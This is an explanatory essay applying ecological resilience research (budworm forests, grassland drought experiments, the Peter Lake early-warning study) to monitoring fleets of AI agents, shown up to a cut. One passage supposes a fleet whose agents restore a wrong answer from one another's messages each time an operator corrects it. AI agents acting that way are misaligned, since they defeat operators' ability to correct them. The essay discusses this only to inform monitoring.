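# Robustness and adaptivity in fleets of AI agents: what ecological resilience theory predicts for monitoring

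## What resilience means and how it splits

Resilience is the ability of a system to keep working, or to return to working, when something disturbs it. The word's meaning varies across ecology, engineering, economics and psychology. MBIE's *Resilience definitions*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry, lists three elements that a definition may contain: bouncing back to the earlier position, absorbing a disturbance without crossing a critical threshold, and adapting to prepare for later shocks. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, a newsletter article from the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes that composite electricity poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to restore.

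The same question arises for groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and acts using software tools. A fleet is a group of agents that run at once and use or react to one another's outputs. For example, one agent may write code that another tests and a third installs, or several hundred may search the same documents and post their findings to a shared log.

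Besides the failure of a single agent, a fleet can suffer two kinds of breakdown. In a coordinated failure, many agents go wrong together because they share a model, an instruction or a data source. In a cascade, one agent's failure causes linked agents to fail, and those failures can cause others. In *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Simon Levin uses the term systemic risk for the potential of a local disturbance to spread and become global. The roboticists Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beyond Robustness* that the failure of just one robot may cascade and undermine the whole team's performance.

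Someone monitoring a fleet wants to know, before anything breaks, how large a shock it can withstand and how well it would recover. Ecologists have studied for half a century whether these are one property or several.

### The budworm forest

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling contrasted two ways of looking at a system. Constancy matters most for a device engineered to do fixed tasks in predictable conditions, so the relevant measures are the size and frequency of its fluctuations. When outside events keep disturbing a system, constancy matters less than whether the relationships within it persist.

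His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was extremely rare. While the forest is young, predators and parasites keep the budworm population low. As the forest ages, fir gradually crowds the spruce and birch. An outbreak requires both mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. The budworm then multiplies beyond the control of its enemies, which are limited in both number and appetite. Its population grows until it has killed so many trees that it collapses to its old low level. Spruce and birch, which suffer less, become more common, young fir grows back thickly, and the cycle starts again.

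Without the budworm outbreaks, fir would crowd out the other trees. Holling (1973) therefore distinguished stability from resilience. He defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the populations. By these definitions the budworm forest is highly unstable but very resilient, and Holling argued that it is resilient because it is unstable.

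That causal claim rests on an interpretation of one forest's history, and Holling granted that one could also describe the outbreaks as a single stable cycle of large amplitude. He found wider support in K. E. F. Watt's analysis of thirty years of records on every major forest insect in Canada. Populations in regions with extreme climates fluctuated widely but survived the extremes, while those in milder regions were steadier but coped worse with a rare bad year. This is a correlation, and the regions may differ in other ways, but it shows across a large body of data that steadier populations are not necessarily better at enduring extremes.

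Holling's reverse case was the fish of the Great Lakes. The catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed, leaving the trout near extinction by the 1950s. Holling argued that decades of harvesting had reduced the population's ability to withstand further losses, with no obvious sign of trouble, so a small number of extra deaths from the sea lamprey, an invading predator, was enough to cause the collapse. He thought something else would have caused it if the lamprey had not come.

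Lake herring in Lake Erie crashed in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution, and showed no sign of returning when fishing eased. This pattern, in which a shift persists after its cause is removed, is called hysteresis. Holling admitted that his sample of cases was biased. Few systems had long records, and some badly disturbed ones had recovered fully, though mostly where species could move back in from outside.

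### A ball in a valley

More than twenty years later, Holling (1996) restated the contrast in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* with a picture the field still uses. A ball on a landscape of hills and valleys represents the state of a system. Each valley is a basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which the ball rolls back to the same resting place. The crest between two valleys is a threshold, and a ball that crosses it rolls down the other side and stays there.

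Holling calls the near-equilibrium view engineering resilience. It assumes that there is only one valley, or only one that matters, and measures how strongly the ball resists a push and how quickly it returns. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) uses the term more narrowly, for the speed of return alone. Ecological resilience assumes that there may be several valleys, and measures how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another valley.

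A short equation shows why a measurement of return speed need not reveal the size of the valley. Let x be the distance of the ball from the valley floor, on the side that faces the threshold, and let it change at the rate

dx/dt = −k·x·(1 − x/w).

The bracket is nearly 1 close to the floor, so the displacement shrinks at the rate k. The motion stops at x = w, and beyond w the sign flips and the ball moves farther from the floor. So k is the recovery rate and w is the width of the basin on that side, and either can change without the other. An observer who sees only small knocks can estimate k very well but learn almost nothing about w. In many real systems, one slow change lowers both, so recovery takes longer as the system nears the threshold. This effect is called critical slowing down.

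The landscape can also change. Holling drew a valley that grows shallower over time, so that a smaller and smaller push can move the ball to another valley, until it moves with no push at all. He thought managers often cause this by succeeding at another goal. In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide spraying in eastern Canada kept the budworm down, delayed the death of trees and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. Meanwhile, moderate infestation persisted across larger and more uniform areas of partly protected forest, so the next outbreak could be more intense and extensive than any before it. Output was steady and the system looked sound by the engineering measure, but the size of the shock it could absorb was shrinking.

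Holling concluded from such cases that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. To test this, he collected data on the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, whose temperature varies most, about 30 for cold-blooded water animals, and about 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. The trend fits his claim, but three broad groups of animals are too little evidence that it always holds for forests or fisheries, let alone software.

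Holling explains that birds and mammals also thrive, despite their narrow range of body temperature, because five different mechanisms regulate it. Each works over a somewhat different range of conditions, so one takes over where another weakens. Similarly, 35 species of insect-eating birds help control the budworm, and each is most effective at a different density of prey. Holling called this functional diversity. The related term response diversity means variety in how the members of a system react to the same shock. Identical copies of one agent, with the same instructions and data, would have little response diversity.

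### Four quantities and three ways to group them

Writers on resilience often conflate four quantities in the valley picture. Resistance is how little a given shock changes the system. Recovery rate is how fast the system returns towards its earlier state. Basin width is how far the system can move and still return. The capacity to reorganise is the ability to find or build another workable arrangement when the present one fails, and it cannot be measured within a single fixed valley.

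Three pairs of terms are in common use, and they sort the four quantities differently.

| Quantity | For the ball | Engineering / ecological resilience | Resistance / recovery | Robustness / adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | How little a push moves it | Engineering | Resistance | Robustness |
| Recovery rate | How fast it rolls back | Engineering | Recovery | Disputed |
| Basin width | How far it can go and still return | Ecological | No place | Mostly robustness |
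| Capacity to reorganise | Reaching or making another usable valley | Partly ecological | No place | Adaptivity |

Holling's split groups resistance with recovery rate, and the next split separates them. Simple models can tie the two together, so it takes evidence to show whether they vary separately. In the equation above, a weak, steady push p holds the ball about p/k from the floor, so a valley with fast recovery also resists steady pushes well. How far a sudden blow moves the ball depends on how much of its force the system's buffers absorb first, and has no such link to k. A steady push stronger than k·w/4 drives the ball over the threshold, so that limit depends on both the recovery rate and the basin width.

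Robustness is the ability to keep structure and function during a shock, and adaptivity is the ability to move to other workable arrangements. Frank Schweitzer and colleagues, who study teams of people as complex systems, combine the two in a formula for resilience. Prorok and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots but call the adaptive side resilience. In their usage, a robust team withstands trouble without changing its structure, while a resilient team transforms itself to meet conditions that nobody modelled.

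Recovery rate can reflect either robustness or adaptivity. Prorok and colleagues report that engineers have classically treated it as a measure of robustness, which makes sense if the system recovers with its old structure intact. But output may also recover because someone has rearranged the work, and the two kinds of recovery can look the same from outside.

In *Resilience*, Nisioti, Clark and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity by considering structure and function separately. A system that maintains a minimum level of fitness is strongly robust if both stay the same and weakly robust if only its structure changes. It is strongly adaptable if both change and weakly adaptable if only its function changes. They would therefore call a fleet weakly robust if it hands a broken agent's work to the others and delivers the same product, whereas Prorok and colleagues would call it resilient.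 Levin finds the same inconsistency in ecology, where some traditions use "robustness" to mean both withstanding and recovering, and others use "resilience" to mean the same thing. A claim that a fleet is resilient therefore means little unless its author says which quantity they mean.

### Who does the reorganising

Holling's early work treats reorganisation mainly as something that happens to a forest. Walker and colleagues wrote about places where people and nature depend on each other, such as farming districts and fisheries, and separated the condition of the system from the skill of the people who manage it. They define resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in the system to influence that resilience. Transformability is the capacity to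 create a fundamentally new system when the existing one becomes untenable.

A polluted lake illustrates adaptability. Phosphorus from farmland feeds algae, which turn the clear water murky. Managers can chemically bind the phosphate in the lake, which moves the ball back towards the clear valley but leaves the landscape unchanged. They can also change farming practice so that less phosphorus builds up in the soil, which widens the clear valley and shrinks the murky one. Southeastern Zimbabwe provides an example of transformability. Decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land there when a severe drought struck in the early 1980s. Ranchers then removed the livestock and fences and merged many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies for tourism and hunting. The cattle system did not recover, and people made their living from wildlife instead.

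Walker and colleagues also divide resilience into four aspects. Latitude is the width of the basin, and resistance is the difficulty of moving the system within it. Precariousness is the distance between the system's current position and the threshold. It matters for monitoring because a wide basin does little to protect a system already at its edge. Panarchy is their term for the influence of larger and smaller systems on the one under study. This influence can endanger a system that has not itself changed, by moving the threshold past the system's position. A monitor that tracks only that position would not detect the danger.

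Engineers reached a comparable list from studies of accidents and emergencies. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts uses of the word into four groups: rebound from trauma to equilibrium, robustness, graceful extensibility, and architectures that sustain the ability to adapt as conditions change. Rebound corresponds to recovery rate, and robustness to resistance and, less exactly, to basin width. The last two both concern the capacity to reorganise. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch to meet a current surprise, and the fourth group covers keeping that ability for future surprises.

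Graceful extensibility concerns what happens at the edge of the basin. Every system has finite resources, so it can handle only a limited range of events. When events go beyond that range, a brittle system collapses quickly, while a gracefully extensible one draws on new resources, responses and priorities, as a hospital emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing the room for manoeuvre a system has left with what current and coming demands will require. A fleet whose queue grows faster than its agents can clear it is close to saturation, even if every agent is working correctly.

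Woods describes three ways in which this ability breaks down. In decompensation, disturbances pile up faster than the system can respond, until it has no responses left. Groups can also work at cross-purposes, each achieving its local goal but making the common one harder to reach. And an organisation can get stuck in an outdated approach, explaining away the evidence that conditions have changed; Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His evidence comes from case studies of people in hospitals, armies and other organisations, who notice trouble early and improvise. These cases don't show whether software agents do the same.

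### Two fleets with the same score

Suppose that two fleets each complete 100 tasks an hour. A shock cuts fleet A to 90, and its output climbs back in a straight line over 20 hours. The same shock cuts fleet B to 50, and its output climbs back over 4 hours. A common way to condense such a curve into one number is to take the area between normal and actual output, which here is the number of tasks lost. With a straight-line recovery the area is a triangle, half the depth of the drop times its duration:

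- Fleet A: ½ × 10 × 20 = 100 tasks
- Fleet B: ½ × 50 × 4 = 100 tasks

Fleets A and B have the same score but opposite weaknesses. At the worst moment, B loses five times as much output as A, but it recovers faster. B's hourly output rises by 12.5 tasks each hour, compared with 0.5 for A. An operator who saw only the score could not tell which fleet needs better protection against disruption and which needs faster repair.

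Which weakness does more harm depends on the fleet's work and the shocks it will face. If customers need at least 70 tasks an hour, A always meets that need after a single shock, while B falls short for 1.6 hours. If the shock recurs every ten hours, B is back at 100 each time, but A has reached only 95 when the second shock hits. If each shock again removes 10 tasks an hour from A and its pace of recovery stays the same, A's low points are 90, 85, 80 and so on. By the ninth shock, 80 hours after the first, A is down to 50, the same as B's lowest point, and further shocks would lower it more.

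The curves do not measure basin width. They show only that B recovered from losing half its output and A from losing a tenth, so less is known about A's limits, even though A looked steadier. If A had a threshold at 87 tasks an hour, the first shock would not have revealed it, and the second would push the fleet across it. The curves also do not show whether a fleet reorganised, since they would look the same whether the original agents had restarted or others had taken over their work.

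### Resilience of what, to what

Any of these measurements requires choosing what to protect and against what. *From Metaphor to Measurement*, published by Carpenter, Walker and colleagues in 2001, put this as the question of resilience "of what to what" and required anyone measuring resilience to name the system's state, the disturbance and the time scale.

They illustrated a complete answer with a model of a lake. The state is clear water, and the disturbance is a sudden inflow of phosphorus. When phosphorus in the water is low, iron compounds hold the rest in the sediment. When it is high, algae grow, sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen near the bottom. The sediment then releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The lake therefore has two stable states, with an unstable balance point between them.

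The resilience of the clear state is the distance from the clear equilibrium to that balance point, measured in units of phosphorus in the water. This distance depends on how much phosphorus the sediment already holds. With little in the sediment, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, and its resilience is infinite in the model. With a lot, the lake turns murky from any starting point, and the resilience of the clear state is zero. Between these extremes, resilience is finite and shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment. This phosphorus changes slowly and out of sight, so resilience can fall while the water people look at stays clear.

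The choice of disturbance matters as much. Levin cites a class of "robust, yet fragile" systems, which withstand the kinds of disturbance that shaped them but break under new ones. Tropical ecosystems may cope better than temperate ones with normal stresses and worse with novel ones, so which is more resilient depends on the stress. Similarly, a fleet tested against crashed agents may break when an agent keeps running but passes on wrong results.

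Whether a system seems resilient can depend on the time scale and on outside help. Carpenter and colleagues observe that iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. But once too much forest had gone, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. A region that survives drought on supplies from the rest of the country persists only because of that subsidy, and if many regions need it at once, the country itself may be in trouble. Similarly, when a fleet recovers because engineers step in, its record reflects the resilience of the fleet and the engineers together. That record is a poor guide to what will happen when several fleets fail at once and need the same engineers.

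Resilience is also not good in itself. Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient, and Levin adds economic depressions. If a fleet settles on a wrong answer, and its agents restore that answer from one another's messages each time an operator corrects it, the fleet is resilient in the full technical sense. Carpenter and colleagues give managers of a murky lake the task of breaking down its resilience, the opposite of their task in a clear lake.

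## Grassland plots in drought: withstanding and recovering measured apart

Fleets A and B are invented examples of two systems that lose the same output in opposite ways. To find out whether real systems differ like this, we need to measure many of them before, during and after comparable shocks. Grassland ecologists have such measurements. They sow small plots with one to several dozen plant species, then harvest and weigh the growth each year. The weight of new growth, called productivity, is the plot's output, and an unusually dry or wet year is the shock.

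### Forty-six experiments

An influential 1994 study reported that diverse grassland changed less in a drought and recovered faster afterwards. But its researchers had not set the number of species themselves, so differences in soil or in the kinds of plants could have explained the result. Isbell, Craven and colleagues, in *Biodiversity increases the resistance of ecosystem productivity to climate extremes* (2015), pooled 46 experiments from Europe and North America that had randomly assigned the number of species to each plot. They compared each year with a century of weather records for the site. They classed a year as extreme if one that dry or wet came less than once a decade, and as moderate if one came between once in four years and once in ten. The experiments covered 108 moderate or extreme years and 87 normal ones.

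Let N be a plot's productivity in normal years, E its productivity during the event, and A its productivity in the year after. The two measures are then:

- Resistance: Ω = N / |E − N|
- Recovery: Δ = |E − N| / |A − N|

Isbell and colleagues call Δ resilience, meaning speed of return, so it corresponds to the recovery rate. If a plot that normally yields 100 falls to 50 in a drought, Ω is 2. If it yields 75 the next year, it has closed half the gap, and Δ is also 2. A rebound to 125 gives the same Δ, because the formula measures distance from normal in either direction. Both formulas also work for wet years, when plots usually grow more than normal.

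Diversity clearly raised resistance. Productivity changed by about 50% during an event in plots with one or two species (Ω ≈ 2), but by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32 species (Ω ≈ 4). This held for dry and wet events, moderate and extreme ones, and events lasting 3 to 24 months. Isbell and colleagues detected no overall effect of diversity on recovery. A year after an event, plots were on average only about 10% closer to normal productivity than during it (Δ ≈ 1.1), often because they had overshot it.

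The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on resistance. Eight of the experiments that gave a resistance score could not give a recovery score, and the unexplained scatter between plots was about twice as large for recovery. Δ also gives a low score to a plot that barely regrows and to one that regrows too vigorously, so it could hide a difference between them. After wet events lasting a year or more, diverse plots did score lower on recovery. Isbell and colleagues add that resistance and recovery may be impossible to separate fully when shocks come close together, because lasting damage from one event is counted in the next. They repeated the analysis for events followed by several normal years, measuring recovery after two years instead of one, and again found no effect of diversity on recovery. We can therefore safely conclude that diversity affected resistance much more consistently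 than recovery, but not that it never affects recovery.

Unplanted grassland shows a similar pattern. *Multiple Community Properties Drive Ecosystem Resistance and Resilience to Extreme Climate Events* (2026) draws on nearly 40 years of data from three long-term research sites. In unfertilised plots, the number of species mattered for resistance to extreme dry events, while evenness (how equally the species share the plot) mattered for resilience. If different properties of a community drive resistance and resilience, a manager can strengthen one without changing the other.

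### Correlations, and one that is partly arithmetic

There is also evidence that the abilities are linked. In *On the dimensionality of ecological stability*, Donohue, Petchey and colleagues (2013) argued that ecologists should study how measures of stability correlate instead of treating each one alone. Two measures that rise and fall together amount to one dimension, so an observer needs only one of them. In a field experiment on a community that included limpets and bivalves, stability had considerably fewer independent dimensions than if its components were unrelated. But strong disturbances changed the correlations and could even break them. A correlation found in calm conditions may therefore not hold during a strong disturbance, when an observer most needs it.

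Later work on grasslands disagrees about how general this is. Donohue, Yang and colleagues (2017) reported in a conference abstract, *Disturbances increase the complexity of ecological stability at the global scale*, that the links weakened under every treatment applied to grasslands around the world, whether extra nutrients, less grazing or both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication*, studied 55 sites from the same research network and found that fertiliser did not change most of the correlations. Of the ten possible pairs among five measures of stability, only four were correlated to begin with for the weight of plants, four for the mix of species, and two for the number of species. On either account, one measure is not enough to describe the stability of a fertilised grassland.

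Chen and colleagues also found that resistance and recovery were generally negatively correlated, for both the weight of plants and the mix of species. They call this a trade-off, which suggests that a community pays for toughness with slowness. However, they used the same two measures as Isbell and colleagues, and part of the correlation follows from the formulas. The size of the drop, |E − N|, is on the bottom of one and on the top of the other. Multiplying them cancels it:

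Ω × Δ = N / |A − N|

The product of resistance and recovery measures how close a plot is to normal a year after the drought. Suppose two plots both normally yield 100 and both yield 90 in the year after a drought. If one fell to 50 during the drought and the other to 80, the first has a resistance of 2 and a recovery of 5, while the second has a resistance of 5 and a recovery of 2. The second plot's recovery score is lower only because it had less yield to regain. An error in weighing the drought-year harvest also pushes one score up and the other down.

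*Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability*, a 2026 study of grasslands in Inner Mongolia, found a negative correlation between resistance and resilience and offers a similar explanation, that communities that lose little in a drought have less room to rebound. By contrast, *Increasing connections among temporal invariability, resistance and resilience of alpine grasslands* (2022) reports that the two were independent on the Tibetan Plateau. So a negative correlation does not by itself show that greater resistance slows recovery. The same arithmetic applies to fleets of agents, so anyone who ranks them by speed of recovery should compare drops of similar depth. Otherwise, the fleets that lose least may rank worst.

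### When one measure can stand in for another

The best case for using one measure instead of both comes from predicting steadiness, which ecologists calculate as a plot's average productivity over many years divided by its standard deviation. In *Predicting temporal stability and resilience from resistance and recovery*, Isbell, Mori and colleagues (2026) used the world's longest-running biodiversity experiment, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Resistance in a single year predicted steadiness over a quarter of a century with moderate accuracy, and adding recovery improved the prediction only slightly. Predicting resilience, which they now define as closeness to normal soon after a shock, required both measures.

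The prediction also works in the other direction, from a plot's past steadiness to its response to drought, which matters more for anyone who wants a warning. When an extreme drought struck Cedar Creek in 2021, the team already had forecasts of how each plot would respond, based on its steadiness from 1996 to 2020, according to the University of Minnesota's *A new model for predicting plant resistance*. The average error was about 3%, so the researchers had in effect measured resistance before the shock, without having to cause one.

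The forecasts needed at least 17 years of data to become dependable, and they were less reliable for single species than for whole plots. They concern resistance, not basin width, and come from one site. In Inner Mongolia, steadiness was linked to resistance in the wetter types of grassland but more to recovery in desert steppe, where growth comes in pulses after rain. This makes sense because where plots usually recover within a year, most of the variation in the record comes from the drops themselves, but where recovery takes longer or the next shock comes sooner, the speed of recovery also affects that variation.

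The type of disturbance also matters. *The dimensionality of stability depends on disturbance type* (2019) uses models of five natural communities to compare disturbances that strike at random, those that strike particular species and those that strike particular places. The type of disturbance changed how the measures of stability were related within populations, but its intensity did not. The Cedar Creek forecast predicted a grassland's response to a dry year from its past fluctuations through wet and dry years. It might have predicted the response to a new plant disease much less accurately.

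A fleet of agents can log more observations in a day than a grassland experiment collects in decades, so the 17 years need not be an obstacle. But the log must contain enough disturbances of the relevant kind, because steady output under varying workloads may be no guide to how the fleet will handle a false instruction.

### A prairie that recovered with different plants

An experiment on the Konza Prairie in Kansas revealed a limitation shared by all these measures of productivity. David Hoover, Alan Knapp and Melinda Smith subjected plots of native prairie to two years of extreme drought and reported the results in *Resistance and resilience of a grassland ecosystem to climate extremes* (2014). Productivity fell below the lowest level recorded there in almost 30 years, so resistance was low by any measure. Productivity then recovered completely in the first year after the drought.

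The plants responsible had changed. The drought hurt both grasses and forbs (broad-leaved flowering plants), but the dominant forb suffered much more than the dominant grass. When the rain returned, the grass multiplied quickly and made up for the missing forb. The prairie had regained its function, the production of plant matter, but not its composition, the mix of species. In the valley picture, the ball had not rolled back to its old resting place, although measuring total growth alone would suggest it had. The recovery was a case of adaptivity, or what Nisioti and colleagues call weak robustness.

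Hillebrand, Langenheder and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposing multiple dimensions of stability in global change experiments*, measured both function and composition in plankton kept in bags of 500 to 750 litres of lake water. In three Swedish lakes, they darkened the water with humic matter, the brown residue of decayed plants. In Austria, they halved the light reaching three plankton communities, using either filters or stirred-in sediment. They then compared the disturbed bags with undisturbed ones for 20 to 32 days.

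By the end, the quantity of plankton had in most cases returned to the level in the undisturbed bags, but in nearly every group the composition moved further from the undisturbed state as the weeks passed. Its final similarity to that state ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. How fast a bag's plankton recovered in quantity was almost uncorrelated with how fast it recovered in composition (−0.03).

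Where species composition stayed or ended close to that of the undisturbed bags, the quantity of plankton was nearly normal. Where composition differed, the quantity could be higher, lower or the same. Intact composition therefore suggests near-normal function, but normal function is poor evidence that composition is intact. The closed bags may exaggerate how long the changes lasted, because a species that died out could not drift back in as it might in an open lake. But Hillebrand and colleagues cite the Konza experiment and others in open habitats as cases of the same separation between composition and function. In Chen and colleagues' fertiliser experiments, too, added nutrients made the mix of species less resistant to dry and wet seasons but had no such effect on the weight of plants.

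A change in species composition matters even after output returns to normal, because the new community will face the next shock. *Multiple Community Properties Drive Ecosystem Resistance and Resilience to Extreme Climate Events* states that extreme events directly reduce the number of species, which may erode resistance to later events. Several of the Konza researchers have since reported, in the title of a conference talk, that legacies from extreme drought increase sensitivity to future extremes (Smith, Knapp and colleagues, 2016). In a fleet, the counterpart of species composition is which agents do which work, with what models, tools and sources. If half the agents fail and the rest take over their tasks, the output can look normal even though the fleet has lost its spare capacity.

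### Why variety helped

The Konza prairie recovered because its two main plants did a similar job but reacted differently to drought, which ecologists call response diversity. Recovery depended on both the similarity and the difference. If the grass had suffered as badly as the forb, nothing would have been left to expand. If the grass had survived but could not grow into the empty space, productivity would have stayed low. More generally, ecologists use the term insurance effect when a function stays steady because some of the species performing it can take over as others decline.

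A standard formula for the variation of an average shows why numbers alone are not enough. Suppose that n species contribute equally to a plot's output, that each one's output has a standard deviation s, and that the outputs of any two have a correlation r. The standard deviation of their average is then

s × √((1 + (n − 1)·r) / n).

With 16 species that vary independently (r = 0), the swings are a quarter as large as for one species. With r = 0.5, they are still 73% as large, and adding more species cannot reduce them below 71%. With r = 1, the swings are as large for 16 species as for one. Likewise, adding identical copies of an agent raises a fleet's capacity but does not protect it against an input on which they all fail.

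The results of the 46 grassland experiments fall between the extremes. Plots with 16 to 32 species have sixteen times as many species as plots with one or two. If species reacted independently, the formula would predict swings a quarter as large in the plots with more species, but the observed changes during climate events were about half as large. The comparison is rough because species never contribute equally, but it is consistent with drought depriving every plant in a plot of water at once.

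The number of species is also only a proxy for response diversity. At Konza, the different responses of one grass and one forb were enough to restore the whole prairie's output. But with the forb depleted, the prairie relied more on the grass, so other plants could have compensated less if a later shock had hit the grass hardest.

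## A lake and ten beehives: whether slow recovery warns of collapse

The Cedar Creek forecasts used a grassland's ordinary ups and downs to predict how far a drought would move it, but not how much farther it could move and still return. For about twenty years, ecologists have tried to detect when a system is nearing such a limit, or threshold, through critical slowing down, the lengthening of recovery times. They look for it in early-warning signals, statistics such as rising variance or autocorrelation that anyone can compute from a routine record. If these signals were reliable, someone monitoring a system could learn that a threshold was near without understanding the system in detail or causing a shock.

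### What slowing down does to a record

Let x be the distance of a system from its resting place, and suppose that small random disturbances keep pushing it about. The simplest model is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW.

The term −λx dt pulls the system back at the recovery rate λ, which is the same quantity as k in the equation for the ball in a valley. The term σ dW adds a random kick with variance σ² dt in each short interval dt. During that interval, the pull reduces the variance V of x by 2λV dt, and the kicks raise it by σ² dt. The two effects balance when

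V = σ² / (2λ).

Autocorrelation is the correlation between x at one time and x a fixed interval later. Because the kicks average out to zero, the expected distance after an interval Δt is the starting distance multiplied by exp(−λΔt). The autocorrelation is therefore

exp(−λΔt).

Suppose the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per hour, the kicks stay the same, and an operator takes a reading every hour.

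| | λ = 1 per hour | λ = 0.1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Return time, 1/λ | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Variance | 0.5σ² | 5σ² |
| Autocorrelation of hourly readings | 0.37 | 0.90 |

When a system recovers quickly, most of the effect of a disturbance is gone by the next reading. Slower recovery lets the effects of successive disturbances accumulate, so the readings vary more widely and each is more similar to the one before.

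In the valley equation, recovery rate and basin width can change independently, so slowing down is evidence about the threshold only if the same cause shrinks both. A single cause does shrink both at a saddle-node bifurcation, the kind of threshold ecologists most often have in mind, where the valley floor and the crest beside it approach each other, merge and vanish. Its standard equation is dx/dt = u + x², where u is a condition that starts below zero and worsens as it slowly rises. The floor lies at −√(−u) and the crest at +√(−u), so the basin is 2√(−u) wide. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) derives the recovery rate at the floor, which is also 2√(−u), so both reach zero when u does.

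Other kinds of change can lead to collapse without slowing recovery first. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes a model by Titus and Watson in which a slow change makes the basin narrower and steeper. Recovery speeds up as the collapse approaches, and variance and autocorrelation fall, which someone watching for them to rise would mistake for a good sign.

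The signals can also rise when no threshold is near. If the random disturbances become twice as strong, the variance quadruples although λ has not changed. A fleet of agents with an increasingly erratic workload would show this rise in variance even if it cleared each surge as fast as before. In this model autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the disturbances, σ, so a rise in both statistics is better evidence than a rise in variance alone. But autocorrelation also rises without any slowing if the disturbances last longer, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that a change of measuring instrument can shift both statistics.

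### Peter Lake

In the summers of 2008 to 2010, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the signals by deliberately pushing a whole lake from one food web to another (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). They used two small neighbouring lakes in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to Seekell (2023), whose dissertation dealt with the experiment. Small plankton-eating fish, including pumpkinseed sunfish and golden shiners, dominated Peter Lake (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Limnology researchers find early warning indicators of major ecological change*). Largemouth bass, which eat such fish, already dominated the other lake, which the team left alone as a reference.

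Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more in July 2009. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young. As the predators grew, the small fish gathered in shoals and became scarcer. Larger water fleas came to dominate the zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, and the amounts of zooplankton and algae began to swing widely. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

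The team tracked the algae with floating sensors that measured chlorophyll, their green pigment, every five minutes. They computed each day's signals from the previous 28 daily values. The variance in Peter Lake was much higher than in the reference lake for most of 2009 and early 2010. The estimated recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July, and autocorrelation approached one at about the same times. The fluctuations also became slower, with the first signs in late 2008.

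Carpenter and colleagues concluded that warnings appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. This does not establish a year's notice of a threshold, because nobody knows when the lake passed the point of no return, or whether it had one. The team acknowledge that the signals appeared while the transition was already under way, and they did not test whether removing the bass at the first warning would have stopped it. An operator who must act before a threshold needs to know how much time remains to act after a warning, which the experiment did not measure.

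The comparison between lakes makes it unlikely that the signals were a coincidence. Weather affected both lakes, but only Peter Lake showed the signals, and before the experiment its chlorophyll had varied somewhat less than the reference lake's. A shift between food webs should also produce nonlinear behaviour, and a statistical test found this only in Peter Lake. However, the experiment had only one lake of each kind, and the reference lake was already in the state Peter Lake was moving towards. The reference lake therefore controlled for the weather but could not show how often a lake full of small fish produces such signals when nobody adds bass.

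The team also deliberately made the conditions unusually favourable. They changed the lake slowly relative to the plankton's response, sampled it very often and compared it with a neighbouring lake. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter described the result as a validated warning system, but said it requires intense and continuous monitoring.

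### Nine lakes under ordinary monitoring

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested how well the signals perform on the records that lake managers usually have. They collected 15 to 41 years of plankton counts from each of nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel, and averaged them by month and by year. Before testing the signals, they checked which lakes had undergone a critical transition, a sudden shift that happens when a small, gradual change in conditions pushes a system past a threshold.

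They looked for three kinds of evidence: an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to a gradual change in water temperature and nutrients, and two distinct clusters of plankton densities. They also looked for hysteresis. Of the 18 plankton communities, one of algae and one of grazers in each lake, only four met the criteria. In some lakes, only one of the two communities qualified. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where earlier researchers had reported a regime shift, had changed abruptly, but not in the way a critical transition requires.

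The team then split the records into 44 series that were heading for a critical transition and 242 that were not, and counted how often each method classified them correctly. Methods that combined several plankton groups and used all the data up to each date did best, with an estimated success rate of 59% on monthly data and 71% on yearly data. Even for these methods, the uncertainty range included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The classic method, which computes variance or autocorrelation for one group over a moving window, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

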